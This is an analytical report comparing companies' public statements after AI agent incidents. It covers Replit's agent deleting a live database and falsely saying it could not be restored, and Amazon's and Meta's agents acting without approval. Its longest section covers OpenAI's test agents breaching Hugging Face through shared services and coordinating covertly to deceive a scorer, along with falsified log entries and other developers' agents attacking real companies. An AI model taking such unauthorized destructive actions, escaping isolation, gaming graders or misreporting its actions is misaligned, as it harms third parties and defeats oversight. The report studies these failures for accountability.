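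Only seven of the 109 entries were in the main category for agents and similar tools going wrong during ordinary work, although some cybersecurity entries also involved agents. Each of the seven counts as one entry, but they vary widely in seriousness. In one, an agent reportedly deleted a company's live database. In another, an agent completed a small programming task that a project had set aside to help a new volunteer learn.

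The Agent Incident Registry is larger and deals specifically with agents, but it too relies on public sources, and it counts incidents and weaknesses rather than the explanations companies gave. Prahl and Goh's *"Rogue machines" and crisis communication* (2021) examined how companies responded publicly to AI failures, but it appeared before companies began giving language-model agents access to their live systems.

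There may be no large study of what companies say after agent incidents. If so, nobody can yet say what percentage of those statements omit the cause, or whether companies are more or less open about agents than about data breaches. Given the figures for breaches and outages, it is reasonable to guess that many statements omit it. Someone could test this guess with Adams and Moore's approach, by starting with incidents that a customer or outside researcher had documented and checking which of the known facts the company included in its statement.

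## Vendors' statements after agents damaged live systems

A few agent incidents have enough outside evidence to check what the company said. Four of them happened at Replit, Amazon and Meta between July 2025 and March 2026. Each time, a customer or a leak revealed the agent's part before the company discussed it publicly. Incidents that companies kept quiet would not appear in this group, so the four cases can show how a statement obscures or reveals a cause, but not how often statements do either.

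### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it by building an app. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

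When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also told him, wrongly, that he could not undo the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The false answer about recovery is one more reason to distrust the agent's account of its own "panic". Such confessions still attract attention. A founder posting as lifeof_jer titled an account of a later deletion *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

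Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded two days after Lemkin posted about the loss. He wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reported, a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened".

Masad blamed the agent in his statement, but his main remedy was to change the platform's design. Replit began separating the database used for building an app from the one holding its live data. According to its product announcement, quoted by PulseAugur, Replit apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data". This was a root cause, because with two databases the agent could have ignored all eleven warnings without touching the live records. SaaStr admits that it had never imagined the development and live databases were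 the same. Other customers had noticed, and some had complained or set up a second database themselves months before the deletion, but Masad's post did not mention those complaints.

Nobody disputes that the agent deleted the data against instructions, but people disagree about how much of the fault was Lemkin's. The Stack called the app a "pet project", noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts, and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature that the agent had told him would not work. Replit could have cited these facts to blame user error, and it would have been partly right. It blamed its own product instead, which made it easier for other customers to see that their apps had the same weakness.

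Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* mentioned Lemkin's case and listed the fixes, but the company does not seem to have published the post-mortem it promised. It is unclear why the agent issued destructive commands, or whether other customers lost data in the same way. Replit also offered a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted it would enforce a freeze.

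Replit still keeps development and live databases separate, though the change took time to reach everyone. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as a test release in July 2025. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. But users with an older type of development database have to create the separate live one themselves when they publish. Some copied apps also shared a database with the original app until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026. A customer who read only the apology might have assumed that the problem was already fixed for everyone.

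### "User error" at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working in parts of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

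Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Both sides agree that Kiro was involved, that the engineer's permissions were too broad and that the outage affected a single service. In its post, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but does not say how long it lasted or dispute the 13-hour figure.

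Accounts of a second incident conflict. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier disruption. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had already told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error". A spokesperson reconciled the two statements by telling GeekWire that the second event was elsewhere in Amazon. Anyone who read only Amazon's post could have concluded that there had been no second event.

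Access controls were probably a cause. If the engineer's permissions had been narrower, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, so the explanation passes NASA's test. Other conditions also pass it. The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Kiro's choice to delete the environment was another condition. If it had picked a less destructive repair, the broad permissions might have done no harm.

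Amazon's explanation also leaves a gap, because a fault in permissions does not explain why a separate safeguard, the request for confirmation, failed. If Kiro normally asks before acting, then either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had turned the confirmation off, and Amazon has not said which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

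The newspaper also found that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking their progress. A target like that could encourage developers to give agents too much freedom, though nobody has shown that it affected this engineer.

Amazon attributed the incident to "user error", which usually suggests that a customer misused a product, but the user was Amazon's own engineer, running Amazon's agent on Amazon's cloud. Amazon could not claim that another company held the evidence, and it had already written an internal post-mortem. Coombs's theory predicts that a company would rather blame a technical fault than a person. Amazon blamed a person, presumably because it sells the agent, Kiro, and would rather have customers doubt one engineer's settings than the product.

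After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Correcting one engineer's permissions would have required neither. Peer review addresses a different weakness, that one person could let an agent alter a live system without anyone else looking. The employees had described the same weakness, so the remedy supports their leaked account. Amazon deserves credit for publishing the remedy, since other companies could copy it.

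Amazon's comparison with other tools has some merit. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company had blamed a far more serious outage, in October 2025, on a bug in its automation software, so ordinary software can do more damage than Kiro did. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake but replied that, in this case, a person had not. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That would be a strong point if Amazon gave figures comparing how often engineers and agents with the same permissions delete something they shouldn't.

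### Amazon's shop and the outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. It did not say what was wrong with the change to its software or why nobody had caught the problem.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then described a briefing note for a staff meeting. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months. Its list of contributing factors included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. The reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.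 The newspaper had seen both versions.

Amazon replied that the meeting had covered a few unrelated outages from a single week, none of which involved AI-written code. It said only one had involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Roytburg quotes Amazon as attributing the advice to "an agent", so the company may have revised its wording. Amazon did not say whether this outage was the six-hour one.

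Amazon's post also says that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account. An AI tool gave an engineer advice based on an outdated page, the engineer acted on it, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon may mean that the engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the page directly. That would be a fair reason to call the AI tool a contributing factor rather than a root cause, but the tool would still be related to the incident.

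The leaked note and Amazon's post contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Amazon counted outages from one week, while the note described a pattern that began in the third quarter of 2025. AI tools could have been involved in only one of that week's outages and still have contributed to several earlier ones. A manager might have deleted the line because it was embarrassing or because the evidence did not support it. The briefing note was also written before the review, so it could not report the review's conclusions.

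The two sides also disagree about the remedy. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule. Roytburg, citing CNBC, adds that Amazon promised "controlled friction" in an internal document for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Publicly, Amazon said only that it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. Better guidance would help with an outdated wiki, but it would not limit how far the next mistake could spread, a weakness Amazon itself had identified. If engineers fixed that too, Amazon does not explain how in its post.

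OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an automatically written entry in its incident monitor, attributes the outages to poor review of AI-generated code and says they affected AWS. Amazon denies both claims. If Amazon is right, an engineer who relied on the entry would check AI-written code more carefully but leave the old wiki pages in place, so blaming the AI can mislead other companies as badly as blaming user error.

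Amazon has reason to complain about this, but it gave outsiders little information. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, a commentary for businesses, had to draw on phrases from leaked documents and Amazon's brief remark about the wiki. Amazon could have given outsiders a better source by publishing a short technical account of what kind of advice was wrong, what the engineer changed and which limit failed.

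### Meta and the answer on the forum

Also in March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to an incident report seen by The Information, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, employees could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

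When The Information reported the incident, Meta confirmed it and said that "no user data was mishandled". The company also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Both statements are about the incident's consequences.

TechYes' *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (2026) reproduces part of an interview that a spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, gave to the news site The Verge. Clayton argued that the agent had only posted inaccurate advice, as a human could also have done. A disclaimer had made clear that the advice came from a bot. Clayton said the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

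Clayton corrected a real misunderstanding. A person made the change that exposed the data, but headlines about a "rogue" agent suggest that the software did it. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) also uses the word "rogue" and refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta had said only that its tool was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

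Clayton's claim that the agent "took no action" apart from answering a question leaves out the important fact that it posted the answer on the forum, where someone used the untested advice. According to Briefly, only the engineer who had requested the answer was supposed to see it. That engineer might have spotted the mistake or decided not to share the answer. The Verge similarly pointed out that a person might have tested the advice before passing it on.

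Clayton also did not explain how one employee following bad advice could expose so much data, or why the exposure took almost two hours to stop. An employee told The Information that other security issues had also contributed, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Meta did not identify those issues in its public comments.

If a colleague's bad advice could have exposed the same data, Meta's systems were vulnerable whether or not it used agents. Clayton's comparison is therefore a good reason to examine the access controls, but Clayton used it to direct attention to the employee, who ended up in something close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Meta said it had resolved the issue but apparently did not announce any change to its agent or its controls. Another company could still decide to stop its agents from posting without approval, but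 the idea would have come from the leaked report.

### Comparing remedies with stated causes

The table sets each company's explanation beside what it said it had changed.

| Case | Main cause the company gave | Change it announced | Weakness the change addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent deleted live data | Separate databases, easier recovery, planning mode | The agent could alter live data while building an app |
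| AWS and Kiro | An engineer's permissions were too broad | Peer review for production access, staff training | One person could let an agent change a live system unchecked |
| Amazon's shop | An engineer's error, which Amazon's systems let spread | Updated internal guidance | Staff or AI tools could rely on outdated information |
| Meta | An employee acted on bad advice without enough checks | None made public | Unknown |

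A company's fix after an incident suggests the cause but doesn't prove it, because the company may also repair unrelated weaknesses or announce a safeguard mainly to reassure customers. Replit, for example, gave its agent better access to documentation, which might have prevented the false claim about recovery but not the deletion. Amazon said it added safeguards after the Kiro outage because it learns from every incident, however small. The link between fix and cause is best supported for Replit, whose own announcement described the old design, and fairly well supported for AWS, where employees independently reported the missing approval.

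A remedy that goes beyond the stated cause also doesn't prove that a company lied. Amazon's engineer did have permissions that were too broad, and Meta's employee could have checked the advice. But both explanations go no further than one person's mistake, and that person or a successor will make others. Amazon could have defended Kiro just as firmly by writing that both the engineer's account and Kiro could delete a live environment, and that no second person had to approve the change. Other companies using agents would then have known which settings to check.

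## How OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach changed in five weeks

OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach on at least five dates between 21 July and 26 August 2026, so readers can compare its early statements with its later ones. Hugging Face and a small team from METR and Redwood Research also published accounts. Outsiders needed leaks or customer complaints to check what Replit, Amazon and Meta had said about their incidents.

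The breach began with ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that OpenAI was using to measure its models' abilities. From 11 to 13 July, agents working on these exercises ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents used the unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From a short notice to two long reports

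Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. The company admitted that two faults in how it processed uploaded datasets had let the attacker in, and it told users to replace their access tokens. It also advised other defenders to keep a capable AI model on their own machines, because the commercial models it tried first had refused to help analyse the attack.

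Hugging Face was vaguer about how quickly it had reacted. The attacker had spread through its systems over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was an alarm that reaches staff within minutes on any day. This suggests weekend alarms had been too slow, though the company did not say so.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It gave an outline, labelled the findings preliminary and promised more details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the event. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’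 in wake of OpenAI attack*.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares Hugging Face's 23-page technical timeline with the seven points OpenAI added to its post on 28 July. The comparison is slightly unfair because OpenAI had contributed to the timeline. OpenAI named its outside advisers on 29 July and gave a much fuller account on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a dated list of events based on the video of the talk.

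On 26 August OpenAI published a long technical report and a blog post summarising it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, presents the METR and Redwood team's findings. The table compares all these accounts on five points.

| Account | Who detected the activity | Earlier warnings | Isolation of the test | Third parties affected | Why the agents attacked |
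|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July, Hugging Face | Hugging Face, "earlier this week" | None mentioned | Not covered | Hugging Face | Not covered |
| 21 July, OpenAI's first post | OpenAI "internally", no date; Hugging Face on its own systems | None mentioned | "Highly isolated" | Hugging Face | To get test solutions |
| 28 and 29 July, OpenAI's updates | Nothing new | None mentioned | No direct internet access | Also four accounts on four other services | Nothing new |
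| 5 August, Black Hat talk, as listed by Willison | OpenAI on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Agents' misbehaviour from May; outage on 4 July | Agents had indirect internet access from 26 May | Also an unnamed "Organization 1" | Not listed |
| 26 August, OpenAI's report and blog post | As above, but the alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI | Staff saw signs in late May; alert on 27 June (report only); outage on 4 July | Shared services gave agents indirect ways out | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, a user of "Organization 1" | Report: to find solutions. Blog post: also to satisfy a supposed scoring check |
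| 26 August, Wijk and colleagues | Outside their scope | Mostly outside their scope | Agents meant to be separate shared a message board | Hugging Face and a Modal customer | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's monitoring apparently never identified its agents' break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening, but a reader of the company's first post would probably conclude that it had. In that post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and the alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI writes that this later attack played no part in the Hugging Face compromise.

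On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and OpenAI learned from this that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

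The sentence in the first post was true, and in the same post OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on its own servers. But OpenAI gave no dates, although the alert was only two days old and the dates can't have been hard to find. Eight days later, Forlini's list of open questions still included when OpenAI had realised it was responsible. The dates would have shown readers one of the most useful lessons of the case, that a company's agents can attack an outsider for days without the company noticing.

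### Warnings in May and June

In July, OpenAI mentioned no earlier warnings. At Black Hat, it revealed that agents had been leaving one another messages since May in an internal service meant for installing software. This activity caused the outage on 4 July. Going by Willison's list, the talk covered what the agents had done but not which employees had noticed.

The August report supplied some of the missing details. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and recognised that the agents were using the software service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

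After the outage, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the message board's existence and significance. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the information failed to reach those leaders or nobody thought it was important.

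Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI might have launched another. But if the leaders in July had known what the responders learned in June, they would have had a strong reason to delay the restart. By NASA's test, the failure to pass on the warning is therefore a plausible root cause. OpenAI's remedies fit this explanation. They include rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.

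The alert of 27 June appears in the body of the report but not in the table of key events at the end. The table's focus on technical events doesn't seem to explain why it leaves out a decision by on-call staff, since it includes the alert of 19 July and the security incident that OpenAI opened after the outage. The blog post also omits the June alert, and its timeline jumps from 26 June to 4 July. Someone who read only the summaries would not have learned about the clearest chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported the alert, so the full report still contained what journalists needed.

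OpenAI also judged itself differently in the two documents. In the report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the blog post, it wrote that the same signals "should have" done so, which admits a failure rather than just a missed opportunity.

### Isolation and other victims

"Highly isolated" described how OpenAI had designed the test environment. The models could reach the network only through the internal service, to install software. But by the time OpenAI used the phrase, its security team had already dealt with agents taking over that service. In August OpenAI conceded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that have internet access. It still kept a heading in the report about evaluations "conducted in a secure environment".

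OpenAI's update of 28 July was more practical because it named the software behind the service, Artifactory, so other companies that used it knew to look for the fix. OpenAI had reasonably left the name out a week earlier, because it was still working on the fix with the software's maker, JFrog, and publishing the name might have helped attackers.

The list of affected parties also grew. The first post named only Hugging Face. A week later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used accounts on four other services, and had only read data on two of them. News reports then described Modal as a victim, but Hugging Face clarified that the agents had entered an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Modal's own systems were intact. OpenAI probably could not have given a complete list on 21 July, and it said it was notifying the services directly. OpenAI still has not named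 "Organization 1", where the agents stored files in a user's account.

In its August report, OpenAI also says that in May, agents in other training tasks found users' leaked Hugging Face credentials online and used them, in one case to set up a route to the internet through Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Even so, it was an early example of the same behaviour towards the same company, and Hugging Face's users had an interest in hearing about it.

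### Answers or the scorer?

Each ExploitGym exercise hides a piece of data called a flag, which an agent retrieves to prove that it has broken into the target program. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning and messages that they attacked mainly to find records that might show how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

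OpenAI's version of the test did not include the scorer check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their generated flags and received full marks.

OpenAI's two documents of 26 August only partly agree on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the report, OpenAI describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack as an attempt to steal answers. The report mentions that agents tried to hide their cheating from the grader, but does not connect this with their decision to attack. The blog post also gives the search for solutions as a main reason, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the grader. Anyone who read only the longer, more technical report would have missed this explanation, which is close to the outside team's finding.

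The explanations can overlap, since a record of a successful earlier attempt might both contain a solution and show what the scorer accepted. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI to read most of the material, so they write that the agents "seemed" to be motivated by the scorer. Still, the report's simpler version is probably incomplete, because an agent that already has the answer doesn't need to steal it, and many of these agents were confident that their exercises had no legitimate solution.

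The difference affects what another company should do. It can keep the answers out of reach if agents are trying to get them, but if agents are trying to deceive the scorer, it would also need to remove impossible exercises, reward agents for reporting that a task is broken, and watch for tampering with the scoring. OpenAI says it is expanding training of this kind.

Early explanations of motive also shaped news coverage. In July, Forlini told readers that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The August blog post quotes an agent reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" shortly before continuing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway.

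The reports also differ on falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify the record of an agent's actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though all were small and looked like tests. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

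### Four phrases

In the headline of its first post, OpenAI said that it and Hugging Face "partner to address" a security incident. The companies were working together, and Delangue supplied a friendly quotation. But the headline presents the attacker's owner and the victim as two helpers, and leaves out that OpenAI's models caused the incident, which the post admits in its opening paragraph. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That is harsh, given how early the admission comes, but the post also promoted OpenAI's security programme for outside companies and called its models' hacking abilities state of the art.

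In the same post, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, which makes the breach sound like the result of too much diligence. This is partly accurate, because OpenAI later found that the agents rarely gave up and behaved worse the longer they worked. But some agents stopped pursuing their own exercises altogether, and according to Wijk and colleagues, some even risked failing their tasks to gather information for the group. "Hyperfocused" also attributes the breach to the models' temperament. In August, OpenAI revealed that it had trained the research model to be persistent, and that the training had sometimes rewarded cheating and tampering with the surrounding systems. Other developers can check their own training for these conditions.

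The August report refers to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of the three was rare at OpenAI. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into as intended. OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to be persistent. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The combination may still have been unusual, but the report contains little evidence of that, and in July OpenAI had said it expected incidents like this to become more common.

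On the day it published that phrase, OpenAI also called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. A warning shot gives other companies a good reason to change, much more than a rare accident would. The metaphor is also defensive. It plays down the harm to Hugging Face, because a warning shot is supposed to miss, and it presents the problem as one for the whole industry. But OpenAI took costly measures too, which are hard to dismiss as public relations. It paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

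### What the outside team could examine

OpenAI invited three investigators (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research), who spent six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The number of transcripts they received grew from about 285 to about 1,300, and they also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

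The terms were narrow:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later, which left about a week.
- The team could address seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had added about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.
- The earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its response were all out of scope.
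- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from a description of the review's scope and terms.

The investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they noted. One of these concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the team paraphrased the others.

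The investigators also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating misbehaviour by AI. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and sharing so much unredacted material. In a footnote, they disclosed that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had influenced some editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The disclosure is unusually frank, but it shows that a company's power to refuse future reviews can affect a current one.

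Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get only a few days. The comparison is partly fair, because OpenAI had erased the first message board when it rebuilt the software service in early July, apparently without realising its importance, and the research model was unavailable. But most of the evidence about the attack itself had survived, and the team got much more of it than OpenAI had first offered.

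The best evidence that the review was independent is that it published findings on the agents' motive and the falsified records that were not in OpenAI's report. The review's greatest weakness is its scope. Nobody outside OpenAI examined why its staff let the test continue in June or restarted testing in July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions.

### What OpenAI could have said in July

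OpenAI has a good defence in several respects. It published its first post a day after linking its agents to the attack, and labelled the findings preliminary. The disclosure was apparently voluntary, since probably no AI incident law required it. Within five weeks OpenAI had corrected or expanded nearly every point in the table and published facts that embarrassed it, including the June advice. Its openness also brought legal scrutiny. By late August state officials were demanding documents, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena that week. The disclosure also benefited others, as the theory of public goods predicts, by prompting Anthropic to review its own tests.

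The post's early date excuses some of its omissions better than others. On 21 July OpenAI could hardly have known how its training had encouraged the agents, or how many outside accounts they had used. It did know when its alert had gone off. It also knew that agents had taken over the same software service two weeks before, because it had opened a security incident and reported a flaw to JFrog. One sentence about that would have warned other companies that fixing one flaw might not stop agents from finding another. The post may have been written without knowledge of the June alert, but OpenAI had five days' notice of a major breach at Hugging Face and access to its own incident records.

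OpenAI was also selectively cautious. It held back dates it already had, but wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were fixated on solving the test. "Probably" would have been more accurate, because the agents' reasons were among the hardest things to establish, and investigators needed weeks and more than a thousand transcripts to study them.

The August documents gave other companies much more to act on. During these tests, OpenAI had not been running the monitors that read its agents' written reasoning. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers could cut attacks on surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Other developers can try both measures, with some caution about the numbers. OpenAI improved the monitors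 using lessons from this incident, so they may do worse against an unfamiliar one.

### What was still missing in August

The exact instructions to the agents remain unpublished. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can alter, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Wijk and colleagues reported only that the agents were instructed to use one specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. Without the full text, other companies cannot repeat the test or tell whether their own prompts carry the same risk.

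Forlini also pointed out that OpenAI's report contains no code and leaves out the messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems. The blog post does print some of the agents' messages, but OpenAI has still given outside engineers less to work with than Hugging Face has.

It is also unclear why the attack faded. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. The investigators suspected that an outside process had ended them, but did not know what it was. If it was a routine shutdown, luck limited the damage more than any safeguard did.

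OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. Less than two weeks later, news broke that the agents had taken over a German wiki, and Fortune questioned OpenAI's openness again because the company had apparently chosen not to disclose the takeover. The public still does not know what the on-call staff could see when they received the June alert, whether they had the authority to stop the test, or why they thought it could safely continue. Any company that leaves agents running overnight would need those details to write better instructions for its own staff.

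## How other organisations described similar breaches during testing

In 2026, agents running on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises run by Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to test their models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests. The models in Irregular's exercises did not all behave alike, but the four developers were all explaining failures in the same company's test environment. Differences between their statements therefore probably reflect how each developer chose to describe the events, as well as the events themselves.

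In a typical exercise, an agent had to break into a fictional company's simulated systems and retrieve a hidden flag. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it did. In tests of Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and some agents attacked the real one. The developers have not named the real companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether several models attacked the same one. Claude Opus 4.7 found accounts on one victim's site that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left, though those agents may have been other copies of the same model.

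### From OpenAI's post to Anthropic's search

OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face, on 21 July, led to the clearest case of one company learning from another's account of an agent incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the three victims. It reached only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

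Over four separate runs in the first incident, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared its fictional target's name, and got into a database. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems ran it before PyPI removed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

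Anthropic searched for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, because OpenAI had revealed that its own models had done so. It could do this without knowing why OpenAI's test had failed, and the causes turned out to be different. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. If OpenAI had waited to disclose until it understood the root cause, the victims in Anthropic's case would probably have waited weeks longer to hear that someone had broken in. An early account can therefore be useful without giving a cause, if it describes what happened specifically enough for others to look for the same thing.

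Anthropic also needed records to search, and it initially searched too few, checking only runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. In August, while preparing records for an outside review by METR, it discovered more runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic reported no other cases of similar or greater severity.

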